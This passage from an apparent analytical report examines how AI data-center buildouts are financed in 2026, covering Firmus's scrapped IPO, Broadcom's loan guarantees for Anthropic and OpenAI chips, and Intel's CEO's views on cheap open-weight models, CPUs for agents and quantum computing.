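| Fermi | Not given | 12.3% to 16.9% | Turbines and other equipment |

In the SpaceX deal, a group of investors provides GPUs and SpaceX leases them, after putting in 15% of the money itself. Fermi, which is developing a power and data center campus in Texas, has loans that cost up to ten percentage points more than the CoreWeave loan backed by Meta's contract. Other CoreWeave loans went as high as 15%.

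This looks more like doubt about particular borrowers than a general lack of money. Lenders provided more than $50 billion for SpaceX, one of the largest sums any company has raised for chips, at about half of Fermi's highest rate. A company in Fermi's position still faces higher payments, though. At 16.9%, payments on the five-year loan of $50 billion are $15.6 billion a year, 28% more than at 7%.

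### Firmus

Several reports of the panel mentioned Firmus because it had withdrawn its initial public offering (IPO), or first sale of shares to the public, three days earlier. Firmus began in 2019 as a bitcoin miner and switched to AI data centers in 2024. It is now a "neocloud", a young company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them to labs and hyperscalers. Its customers include Meta and OpenAI. *What Does Firmus Do?* (Sean, 2026) describes its contracts as multi-year and take-or-pay, meaning customers owe the rent even if they don't use the chips.

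The company was tiny compared with its plans. In the year to June 2026 it lost $68.2 million on revenue of $50.8 million. Over the same period it committed to buy $8.3 billion of chips, about 163 times its revenue, for a data center on the Indonesian island of Batam. It had 46 megawatts of capacity running in Melbourne and Singapore and planned to add 865.

Chips weren't the obstacle. *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that Firmus had access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028. Firmus had also signed customers, but the value of their contracts is uncertain. The directors' letter in its accounts gave $19.4 billion, while Sean notes that the offer document reportedly claimed $72.8 billion.

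Until October, money hadn't been an obstacle for Firmus either. Nvidia, Blackstone, Jane Street and the investment firm Coatue invested $2 billion in August at a valuation above $10.5 billion, roughly double that of four months earlier, according to *Nvidia-backed Firmus raises $2bn more, doubling its value to over $10.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Two months later, Firmus asked stock market investors for about $5 billion at A$11 a share. *Australian Nvidia-backed AI data centre operator Firmus scraps $5 billion IPO* (Murdoch and Chen, 2026) reported that this price valued the company at $30.6 billion, nearly three times the August figure. Morgan Stanley, one of the banks selling the shares, had suggested Firmus could be worth $65 billion to $90 billion.

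The sale fell apart within a week. Information Age's *Australian data centre company Firmus scraps ASX float* (2026) gives the sequence:

- On Tuesday 6 October the founder of CDC, which owns the Melbourne data center where Firmus keeps most of its chips, revealed that the two companies had dropped a A$73 billion plan to build across Australia. He said they were "misaligned". Firmus's chief executive, Oliver Curtis, replied that both sides had agreed to this earlier in the year.
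- By Wednesday night the banks were considering a cut from A$11 to A$9, after a poor response from investors. There was also talk of A$8.25.
- On Friday 9 October Firmus withdrew. It blamed volatile markets and said that the terms available "would not appropriately reflect the strength of the company's business".

Investors objected to more than the lost partnership. Cheng (2026), in *Firmus Technologies withdraws ASX IPO as investors question AI infrastructure risk*, mentions that they are increasingly scrutinizing how companies like Firmus are valued, how much money these companies need and whether they can build what they promise. Even a successful IPO would have paid for only a small part of the five planned data centers, whose cost Information Age puts at $51 billion.

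Firmus's explanation suggests that it could have sold shares at a lower price. At A$9 it would have been worth about $25 billion, still more than twice its August valuation, but the board chose to wait. According to 钛媒体's *据称Firmus在搁置IPO计划后寻求融资至多30亿美元*, existing investors had planned to buy about half of the $5 billion in shares, so Firmus needed only about $2.5 billion from new investors. Its failure to raise that amount is better explained by the price than by a lack of money, though shareholders take risks that lenders avoid.

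### What Firmus did next

On the day it withdrew, Firmus was already talking to existing investors about raising $2 billion to $3 billion privately. Later in October Nvidia was discussing an investment of hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Information's *Nvidia Moves to Back GPU Cloud Provider Firmus After Investors Balk*. Firmus would presumably pay much of any such investment back to Nvidia for chips.

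Firmus had to pay up to $550 million in advance for the Batam chips by December, before its customers there would start paying. On 29 October, Cedar News' *Scrapped Firmus float casts doubt on billions in AI data centre builds* (2026) reported that the failed IPO had put billions of dollars of chip purchases in doubt, according to records filed with the financial regulator.

By late November the company was discussing up to about $4 billion of debt, down from a target of about $7.5 billion two months earlier, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia-backed AI company Firmus mulls US$1.5 billion bond offering* (2026). The package included a $1.5 billion bond at around 8%, and a bank loan at 3.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. Both would run for 69 months, about a year longer than the equipment loans that Cape Fear Advisors described. The money was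 mainly for Nvidia chips at Batam.

The smaller debt package fits how lenders tie the size of a loan to the money shareholders put in. Firmus had planned to spend about A$4.4 billion ($3.1 billion) from its IPO on servers and their installation. If lenders cover 70% of the cost, that amount would support about $7.2 billion of debt, close to the original target. Without the IPO money, Firmus would have to find another investor to put money in first or accept a smaller loan.

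At least two rating agencies had rated the proposed bond BBB, near the bottom of investment grade. But an 8% rate on $1.5 billion would mean $120 million of interest a year, more than twice Firmus's revenue in its last financial year, so bondholders would depend on customers at a data center that isn't finished.

Firmus is still the best single example in Hock Tan's favor. It had customers and chips, but a lack of money forced it to change its plans. If nothing replaces the missing $3.5 billion of debt, it will have to buy fewer chips or buy them later. The price its owners wanted in October was partly to blame.

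### Too much money or too little

Five days before the panel, other speakers in Singapore worried that AI was attracting too much capital. At the Forbes Global CEO Conference, Dilhan Pillay Sandrasegaran, who runs the state-owned investment company Temasek, called the amount "phenomenal" and said it could be more spread out, CNA reported. Ray Dalio gave his warning of a "classic bubble" at the same event.

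Investors in a bubble supply too much money, so Dalio and Hock Tan seem to disagree, but both could be right if they are describing different stages. Projects that need new money every year can have too much one year and too little the next, once investors decide that prices are too high. Pillay's comment suggests another explanation. If most of the money goes to a few famous companies, a company like Firmus can run short even when the total is enormous.

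Nvidia's financing plan is the largest evidence that money is available. In August it announced a partnership with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to set up independent financing platforms and raise more than $500 billion from outside investors. That would pay for about seven months of American data center spending at Furman's rate.

However, the $500 billion is a goal, and nobody has shown how much investors have committed. Four of the six partners also belong to the group behind the SpaceX lease, according to Cape Fear Advisors. If the lease counts toward the goal, adding the two would count the same money twice.

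郑 took the partnership as a sign that Nvidia had recognized its customers' need for financing. A supplier has little reason to organize $500 billion for its customers if it expects them to raise the money themselves. The plan is therefore evidence both for and against Hock Tan's worry about capital.

Anthropic's IPO in November is stronger contrary evidence, because the company has the money. It raised $81 billion, about sixteen times what Firmus had sought. Investors who had refused to buy Firmus shares at A$11 were evidently still willing to fund AI, but they were selective even among the leading labs, since OpenAI was struggling at about the same time to complete a $20 billion round.

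### The record to December

On the day the two chief executives spoke, Stenlund noted that borrowing was already expensive. Six weeks later, The Business Times still described global borrowing costs as elevated and investors as increasingly wary of high valuations.

That doesn't show that lenders had come to see AI companies in particular as riskier. The better measure is the spread, the extra interest a borrower pays compared with a government. If a company's bonds yield 7% when government bonds yield 4%, its spread is three points. If both yields rise by one point, the company pays more, but its spread is unchanged and lenders see it as no riskier than before. The rates in the table of 2026 deals can't show a trend in spreads, because they come from different borrowers with different security. Firmus's 8% bond can't show one either, since it was still a proposal.

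Several projects were waiting for money in early December. Cape Fear Advisors lists these, among others:

- ZanKore's $3.1 billion loan depended on a contract under which Nvidia would pay for capacity that ZanKore couldn't sell, and the two hadn't finished the terms.
- Nscale, a British data center company, was due to receive $1 billion from Nvidia around 16 November, but nobody had confirmed the payment.
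- SB Energy's PORTS-Pike power plants needed a government funding agreement that the parties had yet to sign.
- Fermi's Project Matador had only a non-binding letter of intent.

None of these is a cancellation. Most of them lack a firm promise from an organization that lenders trust, and with one the loan might follow quickly. This is again closer to doubt about returns than to a shortage of money. Some delays have nothing to do with money, since Cape Fear Advisors also names export licenses among the missing conditions.

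Chip sales are the best industry-wide test of whether capital has already become a tighter limit than hardware. If it had, at least some chip companies should have had finished products that customers wanted but couldn't afford. There was no sign of that by December. Nvidia's sales were still growing in the autumn, and Intel couldn't keep up with its orders.

The shortage of chips may be hiding a shortage of capital. If Firmus can't pay for its 2026 chips, Nvidia can probably sell them to somebody else, and the total amount of computing stays the same. Hock Tan expected hardware to become easier to get. If it does, a buyer that runs out of money would leave its supplier with unsold stock.

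## Broadcom's own stake in the boom

Broadcom has more to lose than most suppliers if AI labs run out of money. It sells them chips and has promised to cover part of a loan that pays for those chips. Hock Tan therefore had an interest in what he told the Singapore audience about investors and capital, though it isn't obvious what that interest would have led him to say.

### From $58 billion to $230 billion

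Broadcom (2026) reported revenue of $29.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 2 August. Revenue from AI chips grew 221% in a year to $16.7 billion, or 56% of the total. Most of the rest came from business software. Broadcom's total revenue grew 86%, but excluding AI chips it grew about 20%.

The company forecast $21.7 billion of AI revenue for the following quarter, which would bring the total for fiscal 2026 to about $58 billion. (Its fiscal year ends around the start of November.) Its targets are $115 billion for fiscal 2027 and $230 billion for fiscal 2028. The 2028 target averages $57.5 billion a quarter, more than three times Broadcom's AI revenue in the quarter to August.

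On the September earnings call, Hock Tan said he had "a pretty high degree of confidence" that Broadcom would ship $350 billion of AI chips in two years (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). That is roughly the sum of the two targets. Some analysts on the call thought the forecast was too low. Tan replied that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" but that he wasn't sure customers would have data centers ready for the chips. He also mentioned the memory shortage, which can delay these customers even though Broadcom doesn't supply their memory.

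In Millward's account, Tan didn't include capital among his reasons for caution. Less than six weeks later, in Singapore, he called it the biggest constraint facing "the company", not the industry, according to the Reuters item on KSL. If that wording is right, he was talking at least partly about Broadcom's own order book.

Broadcom was due to report its fourth-quarter results on 9 December. AI revenue near $21.7 billion would confirm the 2026 figure but would be weak evidence about 2028 sales, which depend on data centers that customers have yet to build and pay for.

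### Six customers, two of them borrowers

The targets depend on six customers. AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings* names Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and leaves two unnamed. Google and Broadcom together develop the tensor processing unit (TPU), a custom AI chip that Anthropic also uses. Anthropic expects to deploy 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 in 2028, which would make it Broadcom's largest custom-chip customer in 2027 and 2028. OpenAI plans 1.3 gigawatts of its own chip, Jalapeño, in 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts after that.

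Hock Tan said in September that only two of Broadcom's six customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, need outside financing, according to Webull. He cited 30 gigawatts when explaining the $350 billion forecast. If that figure covers all six customers, Anthropic's 15 gigawatts in 2027 and 2028 are half of it. If OpenAI's further 5 gigawatts arrive in 2028, the two labs' share would rise to about 70%. Most of the planned growth would then depend on companies that can't pay for the chips out of their own profits.

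Broadcom already depended on a few buyers. In its filing for the quarter to 3 May, the company reported that its five largest end customers accounted for about 45% of revenue and warned that losing any one of them could seriously harm the business.

Google has reportedly cut its chip orders for 2027, but this is hard to check because Broadcom doesn't publish its sales to Google. Longer-term evidence suggests that Google will remain a large customer. In April the two companies extended their partnership to 2031, and in June Hock Tan called the relationship "strategic and very substantial", according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. AlphaSense reports a plan to deliver TPUs worth tens of billions of dollars to Google each year.

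A long agreement doesn't fix the number of chips in a given year, so Google could have cut its 2027 orders without breaking it. The cut might also be smaller than it looks, because Google designs the TPUs that Anthropic uses, and some chips could move from Google's orders to Anthropic's without changing Broadcom's total. More of Broadcom's sales would then depend on Anthropic, which has weaker finances than Google and needs loans.

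### The deals, from May to October

Bloomberg's *Apollo, Blackstone Weigh $35 Billion Financing for Broadcom* (2026) reported talks on a loan of roughly $35 billion on 8 May. A month later Broadcom (2026) announced the result, a financing platform called AI XPV, with Apollo and Blackstone as its first large investors. It is meant to pay for more than 20 gigawatts of computing by 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo led the first deal, which covered a little over 1 gigawatt for Anthropic. Apollo called it the largest private financing ever, according to Quartz (2026), and other investors took about half of the debt.

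In August Broadcom sought more debt. Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*, put the new deal at over $60 billion, while Deutscher (2026), in *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing*, put it at up to $100 billion. Both were describing the same plan, which was for $60 billion to $70 billion of senior notes, which a borrower has to repay first, and possibly about $30 billion of junior notes, which the lower figure leaves out. The debt was to fund chips for Anthropic and other companies, which Deutscher thought might include OpenAI.

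The plan to raise more than $50 billion for OpenAI's chips followed in early October, and 金融界 reported on the 8th that it was still under discussion. The next day, *The AI race may be decided by financing* (Brady, 2026) was the headline of Fortune's morning newsletter, so Hock Tan's point about capital was already in circulation when he made it.

Some October reports put the OpenAI financing at $30 billion instead of $50 billion. The lower figure may describe one part of the financing or an earlier stage of the talks. Some reporters may also have confused it with one of two $30 billion amounts in Broadcom's other deals, the part of the June debt that Broadcom guarantees and the junior notes under discussion in August. The available record doesn't show which explanation is right, and the loan isn't final, so its size can still change.

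On 2 October, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *Broadcom Is Lending One of Its Biggest Customers $42 Billion* that Broadcom had just agreed to a different kind of arrangement, in which it would itself lend the customer money to buy its chips. Four days later, in *Here's Why I'm Buying Broadcom Even As Concerns About Circular Financing*, Sirois (2026) connected a fall in Broadcom's shares with its financing of Anthropic. This suggests that Anthropic is the borrower.

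A $42 billion loan would far exceed the $24.0 billion of cash Broadcom held in August, but a company that lends for its own products doesn't need the full amount in cash. Broadcom's chip division spends about 30 cents to produce each dollar of sales, so $42 billion of chips might cost it around $13 billion to supply. The rest of the loan would be deferred payment. The loan might also replace part of the debt under discussion in August, so adding all the sums could count some chips twice.

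| When | Reported amount | For whom | Broadcom's part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | $35bn | Anthropic | Guarantees most of the debt | Closed |
| August | $60bn–$100bn | Anthropic and others | May guarantee some of it | In talks when reported |
| Early October | $42bn | One large customer, probably Anthropic | Lender, according to Ehsan | Agreed, according to Ehsan |
| October | Over $50bn | OpenAI | Arranges the loan | In talks when reported |

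Only the June deal is known to have closed, and its lenders haven't paid out all the money. They pay in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) projects that they will have paid about $24 billion by summer 2027.

### A residual guarantee in numbers

Lenders to a young AI lab worry that the lab may stop paying, and that the chips they then seize may sell for less than the lab still owes. Under a residual guarantee, the supplier promises to cover part of that shortfall.

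The figures in this example are invented. Investors lend $10 billion to a company set up to buy chips and lease them to a lab. After two years, the lab's rent has reduced the loan to $7 billion, of which $5.5 billion is senior debt and $1.5 billion is junior. Then the lab stops paying. The chip supplier has guaranteed the senior debt, up to $2 billion.

1. The company takes back the chips and sells them for $4 billion.
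2. The senior lenders receive all $4 billion, which leaves them $1.5 billion short.
3. The supplier pays them that $1.5 billion under its guarantee.
4. The junior lenders receive nothing and lose $1.5 billion.

The total loss is $3 billion, and in this case the supplier and the lenders each bear half. The resale price decides how they share it:

| Resale value of the chips | Total loss | Supplier's share | Senior lenders' share | Junior lenders' share |
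|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6bn | $1bn | $0 | $0 | $1bn |
| $4bn | $3bn | $1.5bn | $0 | $1.5bn |
| $2bn | $5bn | $2bn | $1.5bn | $1.5bn |

At $6 billion, the junior lenders absorb the whole loss and the supplier pays nothing on its guarantee. At $2 billion, the supplier pays the maximum under its guarantee, and even the senior lenders lose money.

The supplier's two problems tend to occur together, because a lab is most likely to default when demand for AI is weak, and many other owners would then be selling chips too. Custom chips are also harder to resell because they suit one customer's models. TPUs have at least two large users, so Anthropic's could go to Google. Lenders might have more trouble finding another buyer for OpenAI's Jalapeño, which Hock Tan advertises as optimized for OpenAI's own models.

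### What Broadcom promised in June

The actual deal has the same structure. The AI XPV company borrows the money, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loan. Epoch AI gives the debt as $34.5 billion, slightly below the headline figure, in three parts:

| Notes | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Yes |
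| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | No |

If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks, and it then covers what the A1 and A2 investors are still owed. Quartz describes the promise as covering their full outstanding balance, which would suggest $30 billion, but Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion. The full $30 billion is probably never owed at once, because Anthropic will have repaid some of the early debt before the last racks arrive.

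Taking over the lease may be the better choice. If Broadcom found another lab to use the racks, or ran them itself, it would collect rent instead of selling them in a weak market.

Broadcom's guarantee saves Anthropic money. If the $24 billion of A2 notes had carried the B notes' rate, with repayment in five equal yearly installments, each installment would have been about $6.1 billion instead of $5.7 billion. By the reasoning in Epoch AI's analysis, the guarantee is worth at most that 8% difference, because the A2 investors also get paid before the B investors and would accept a lower rate for that reason alone.

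Broadcom could survive paying out the full $29 billion guarantee. It generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to August, so the payout would take a little more than two quarters' worth. But the company also had $59.4 billion of debt. Rating agencies often treat a guarantee as debt when they think the company may have to honor it, and counting all of this one would increase Broadcom's debt by about half.

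A default by Anthropic would also hurt the cash flow that Broadcom needs to pay the guarantee. Deutscher cites a report that Anthropic will provide more than 40% of Broadcom's AI revenue in 2027. Broadcom has also made binding commitments to buy $128 billion of goods, mostly inventory, nearly all of it in fiscal 2027 and 2028. It made those commitments to fill customers' orders, but it would still owe the money if it lost an important customer. The commitments are more than four times as large as the guarantee, though they get little attention in reports on Broadcom's financing deals.

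The bigger difficulty is repeating the June deal. At $35 billion a gigawatt, the platform's goal of 20 gigawatts would cost about $700 billion. Guarantees in the same proportion as in June would come to $580 billion, nearly six times Broadcom's shareholders' equity of $99.7 billion. The most Broadcom would be guaranteeing at any one time would be lower, since labs would repay the early loans while later ones were starting, but it would still be more than a company of its size could credibly promise.

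Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing for frontier labs, at least if established suppliers supported part of the debt. That condition matters more as the deals get larger. Without that support, lenders would have to accept more unguaranteed debt, as the B investors did, or the labs would have to put in more of their own money. Since its IPO, Anthropic can do that more easily than OpenAI. Hock Tan's concern about capital makes sense given Broadcom's position, even if most of its other customers can raise money easily.

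### Whether this is circular financing

Circular financing means a supplier funds its own customers to buy its products. Hock Tan argued in September that Broadcom's deals differ because they support demand that already exists. According to Webull, he compared Anthropic and OpenAI to "two geniuses in the middle of Mongolia" who need help getting to college.

Broadcom's filing partly supports him. On 8 June the company arranged for an investor to take over agreements to buy the racks and the related leases, so those contracts existed before the financing closed. Investors bought $4.5 billion of B notes with no guarantee from Broadcom, so at least some of them were willing to risk money on Anthropic and the value of the racks. Anthropic's short-term rentals in the third quarter confirm that it needed the computing capacity.

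Outside investors supply the cash in the June deal. The platform uses it to pay the suppliers of the racks, and Anthropic's rent repays the investors. Broadcom puts in money only after a default, so this financing isn't circular either.

Critics reply that Broadcom still bears risk from the deal, even if the cash doesn't return to it. Campbell and Pau, writing in The Information a week after the June announcement, called the deal a risky way for Broadcom to boost demand for its chips. They considered it a bigger gamble than Nvidia's similar arrangements because Broadcom has less money than Nvidia.

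When Broadcom and OpenAI announced a plan for 10 gigawatts of chips, dcahn's *Circular Deals & Supply Chain Dynamics* grouped it with deals by Nvidia and AMD and called them all vendor financing. On this view, vendor financing is a less visible way for a supplier to cut prices to stimulate demand. Suppose Broadcom sells $10 billion of chips and guarantees the buyer's loan, with a 10% chance of losing $4 billion. The guarantee costs Broadcom $400 million on average, the same as a 4% discount. But unlike a discount, it leaves reported sales at $10 billion, and any loss comes later.

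This describes the June deal well, and it contradicts Hock Tan less than it seems to. A lab can want chips at full price and want more of them at a discount. Anthropic would probably have leased much of the same capacity even if its payments had been up to 8% higher. It is less certain that anyone would have lent $34.5 billion in the first half of 2026 without a stronger company guaranteeing the debt. The demand existed before the guarantee, but without it Anthropic might not have been able to pay for all the capacity it wanted.

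Hock Tan's defense becomes weaker as the deals reach further into the future. Anthropic's first gigawatt was on order, but the 10 gigawatts it plans to add in 2028 depend on how many customers it has by then. If Broadcom helps finance those chips, it will be relying on a forecast of demand. The $42 billion loan is even harder to defend. If Ehsan describes it correctly, it is circular financing, in which a supplier lends its customer money to buy the supplier's own products.

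His college comparison also leaves out repayment. A gifted student may want to study and still earn too little afterward to pay back the loan. There is little doubt that the labs have talent and need chips, but they may not earn enough over the next five years to pay the rent. Broadcom has agreed to share the loss if they don't.

### Hock Tan's pay

Tan's pay depends on AI revenue. Under a share award that Broadcom disclosed in September 2025, he receives shares if its annual AI revenue reaches $90 billion between fiscal 2028 and fiscal 2030, and three times as many if it reaches $120 billion. The company's target for fiscal 2028 is almost double the higher figure.

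An award like this gives Hock Tan a reason to help customers borrow. Each financed chip counts toward revenue when Broadcom sells it, whether or not the lender is repaid. The award's last measuring year is 2030, but the five-year leases from the June deal will run until at least 2031. A default after 2030 would still hurt Tan because he owns Broadcom shares, but the award carries no penalty for one.

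It also makes his complaint about capital less surprising. If Broadcom misses its targets because labs can't raise money, he stands to lose personally.

### A seller who warns the buyers

Hock Tan still expects AI demand to grow, and Broadcom has staked billions on Anthropic's success. Fortune contrasts Broadcom's profits with his remark, implying that he is inconsistent because he looks down on people whose bets he profits from. That criticism would be serious if he had called AI worthless while selling the equipment for it.

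Tan's remark about customers who waste money on tokens is even less consistent with Broadcom's stake in the boom. If most companies really get nothing for their money and eventually stop paying the labs, Broadcom has guaranteed the debts of a business that will lose most of its customers. To be consistent, he would need to believe that these companies will learn to use AI well, or that the labs can survive on revenue from the minority that already do.

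Others may find the casino remark more believable because a supplier has little to gain from making it. The timing strengthens that argument, because Broadcom was seeking money from lenders for OpenAI's chips that same week, and a remark that made investors more nervous could have raised the interest rate.

However, the remark may have harmed him less than it appears. Apollo and Blackstone study contracts for weeks before they lend, so they probably didn't think an insult to uninformed investors was aimed at them, and they might have agreed with it. Sirois thought the market had overreacted to fears about circular financing, so Tan also had a recent reason to be annoyed with investors who sold.

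Tan's audience included DBS clients with money to invest. Telling them that capital was the industry's scarcest resource was close to a sales pitch, since whoever supplies a scarce resource can ask for good terms. That comment deserves more suspicion than the casino remark, which had little obvious use in attracting money. The June guarantee, in which Broadcom accepted up to $29 billion of risk on Anthropic's ability to pay, is clearer evidence of what Tan believes than either remark.

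## Lip-Bu Tan's forecasts

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, agreed with Hock Tan about capital but was less certain that the money in AI would go to frontier labs. He thought cheap Chinese models were already good enough for many jobs. He also predicted that quantum computing could become mainstream within five years.

### Demand, memory and "real impact"

Lip-Bu Tan thought a marked slowdown in AI was unlikely for two to three years, because adoption and the need for computing were still growing. After that, 龙 reports, he expected growth to depend on whether companies put AI to practical use and could measure the financial benefit. According to Tan and Tan, he said investors increasingly want "real impact" for the large sums they are putting in. The headline of Giannotti (2026), *CEO da Intel cobra setor de IA e faz nova previsão*, attributes to him, in Portuguese, the statement that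 AI "has to make a profit", which is blunter than his English remark about people wanting to see a return.

Bass reports in *Intel CEO says no memory shortage relief until 2028* that in February Lip-Bu Tan forecast a memory shortage until about 2028, based on what two of the main memory companies had told him. His view that growth in memory might slow before growth in other chips can fit with that forecast, because sales can grow more slowly while a product is still scarce. If memory sales rise 80% one year and 30% the next, growth has slowed, even if buyers still can't get all they want.

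The slowdown may start with personal computers. On Intel's earnings call on 29 October, Lip-Bu Tan said that expensive memory had pushed up PC prices and that customers were warning of weaker sales, according to Martin (2026), in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand*. Intel's PC revenue fell 5% in a year, and the company forecast another 20% drop from the third quarter to the fourth. Building fewer PCs leaves more memory for other buyers. Intel expects the slump to last through at least the first half of 2027, so the company would benefit if Lip-Bu Tan is right about memory.

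### "Good enough" for which jobs

Lip-Bu Tan said on the panel that Chinese frontier models cost less per token and that their adoption has been "very fast", according to AsiaOne's *Intel CEO says Chinese frontier AI model adoption has been 'very fast'* (2026). He called DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM "good enough" and described open source as the best way to drive efficiency. He left it to the market to decide which models suit which uses.

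These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers a model learned in training and run the model on their own or rented computers. (Strictly speaking, an open-source model would also include the code and data used to produce it.) Several companies can sell access to the same model, and competition between them pushes its price toward the cost of the computing.

Whether a cheap model is good enough depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a frontier model charges $1 for a job and gets 95% of jobs right, while an open-weight model charges 10 cents and gets 80% right. If each failure takes $5 worth of an employee's time to fix, the average job costs $1.25 with the frontier model and $1.10 with the open-weight one. If each failure costs $10, the average job costs $1.50 with the frontier model and $2.10 with the open-weight one. The open-weight model is cheaper overall whenever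 a failure costs less than $6, so it might suit sorting customers' emails better than reviewing contracts.

The two chief executives differed most on this point. Hock Tan expected most of the value to go to the companies that build frontier models. If Lip-Bu Tan is right, those companies will keep only the work for which customers need the best model.

### If the price falls tenfold

If a task's token price falls to a tenth, customers have to run ten times as many tasks for revenue to stay the same. That takes 3.3 years if use doubles every year and 2.1 years if it triples. If only half of the existing work moves to the cheaper model, the average price falls by 45% and use has to grow by 82%.

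Chip companies need much less growth. In a hypothetical case, a frontier lab charges $10 for a task, of which $2 pays for computing and $8 goes toward training, staff and profit. An open-weight model does the same task for $1, all of which pays for computing.

| Tasks run at the lower price, for each one before | Revenue from customers (was $10) | Spending on computing (was $2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1 |
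| 2 | $2 | $2 |
| 5 | $5 | $5 |
| 10 | $10 | $10 |

Spending on computing recovers once use doubles, but revenue recovers only once use grows tenfold. Even then, a lab that matches the $1 price has no revenue left over for training if its own computing costs $1.

龙 argues that cheap Chinese models put more pressure on investors who have bet on high-end computing. In this example, the pressure falls first on the lab's shareholders. It reaches data center owners if the lab can no longer pay its rent, or if the cheaper models run well on older chips. A tenfold fall across the whole market is still far off, since Anthropic's price cuts have so far had only a small effect on its revenue.

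Cheap models are less of a threat to Intel than to the labs. If agents become cheaper to run, companies will probably run more of them, and each agent needs processors to run its tools, no matter which lab trained the model.

### Quantum on the panel, XPU elsewhere

On the panel, Lip-Bu Tan thought quantum computing might need only three to five years to reach the mainstream, AsiaOne reports, which would mean late 2029 to late 2031. He expected software to help people use some of the necessary infrastructure efficiently.

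Lip-Bu Tan doesn't appear to have made a forecast about "XPUs" on the panel. AsiaOne, IT之家 and 龙 all report his remarks without mentioning the term, which he had used before. His closest statement from later in October came when Intel agreed to buy Classiq, an Israeli quantum software company. *Intel CEO sees quantum computing as third pillar* (Liang, 2026) reports that he described quantum as a "third pillar" alongside central processors and GPUs.

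The term "XPU" causes confusion because the two companies use it differently. Broadcom uses it for its custom AI chips. When Lip-Bu Tan spoke of an "XPU era", he meant a convergence of central processors, GPUs and specialized processors, according to an earlier account on the chip industry site SemiWiki. A Broadcom XPU could be one component of such a system.

On a podcast in June, Lip-Bu Tan said that Intel could offer customers chips tailored to their work if it combined its XPUs, packaging and factories effectively, according to 张 in *陈立武：英特尔的目标是“5-10年10倍”*. That would put Intel in competition with Broadcom's custom chip business.

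### Why agents need central processors

In an AI agent, a model running on GPUs selects the next step, such as running a program it has just written. A central processor runs the program and returns the result to the model as text, and the cycle repeats. Ordinary programs often branch depending on the previous result, so they gain little from a GPU's parallel arithmetic and run better on a central processor.

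A chatbot that only answers questions needs little of the second kind of work. For agents, the number of processor cores (the units that each run one task at a time) follows from how long each stage takes:

cores needed = agents using the model at once × (tool time / model time) × cores per tool

Suppose a GPU server can generate text for 64 agents at once, and each step of an agent's work takes two seconds of text generation and six seconds of running a tool on one CPU core. Three agents are then running tools for every one generating text, so keeping the GPUs busy takes 64 × 3 = 192 cores. If new GPUs halve the generation time, keeping them busy takes 384 cores. Faster GPUs can therefore raise demand for CPUs.

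Some tools mostly wait for a website to respond and hardly use the processor, so the real number varies a lot. Martin says the most autonomous agents are creating a need for one central processor per GPU, four times the current ratio Lip-Bu Tan has given. But an executive at a company that installs Intel systems told Martin that its business customers weren't yet building data centers for such agents. He hadn't seen the shortage Intel describes either, though he suspected server makers had reserved enough processors for customers like his.

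TecStudio's *Intel diz que mercado de CPU para ia pode chegar a us$ 200 bi* (2026) reports Lip-Bu Tan's claim on the October call that CPUs are more efficient than GPUs for agents and that the CPU market could grow fivefold to $200 billion. At constant prices, the market would grow fivefold if the ratio of CPUs to GPUs rose from 1:4 to 1:1 and the number of GPUs rose by 25%. Nvidia's data center business took in more than half of that $200 billion in one quarter.

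The efficiency claim is reasonable for running tools, but not for running a large model. If producing each token requires reading 40 gigabytes of weights, a GPU whose memory delivers 8,000 gigabytes a second can produce at most 200 tokens a second for one user. A CPU with a tenth of that memory speed can produce at most 20.

*Arm CEO* (Liang, 2026) reports that Arm's chief executive has also argued that agents will drive demand for central processors. Arm sells processor designs, so it too would benefit from that demand. The demand needn't go to Intel, because Amazon and Google design their own central processors using Arm's technology.

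### What mixing processors can gain

A model also runs in two stages that suit different hardware. It first processes all the tokens in the user's request together, so the speed of arithmetic sets the limit. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and memory speed matters more. A mixed system can use a different kind of chip for each stage and central processors for the tools.

Intel has demonstrated such a system with its own central processors, Nvidia's GPUs and chips from the startup SambaNova. Lip-Bu Tan said it was two to three times as fast as GPUs alone. That is plausible if writing the answer takes most of the time. For example, a job might take ten seconds on GPUs: two for reading, seven for writing and one for tools. If a specialized chip writes four times as fast, the job takes 4.75 seconds, about 2.1 times as fast. Even if writing took no time, the job would take three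 seconds.

Speed alone doesn't show that the mixed system is the better purchase. If it runs twice as fast as the GPUs but costs twice as much, it saves no money. Moving data between different chips also takes time, and the customer needs software that can divide the work among them.

### What quantum computers can do for AI

A qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Fully describing n qubits can take 2^n numbers, and the electrons in molecules follow the same physics, so quantum computers are promising for simulating molecules. But measuring n qubits gives only n ordinary bits. A quantum program has to make wrong answers cancel out so that the right one is likely to appear, and researchers know how to do that for only some problems.

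Quantum computers aren't well suited to running language models. A model's billions of numbers are stored in ordinary memory, and quantum computers have no fast way to load them. They also make too many errors. If each operation has a one in a thousand chance of failing, a program of 1,000 operations finishes without an error 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 operations almost never does. Generating one token with a large model takes many billions of operations.

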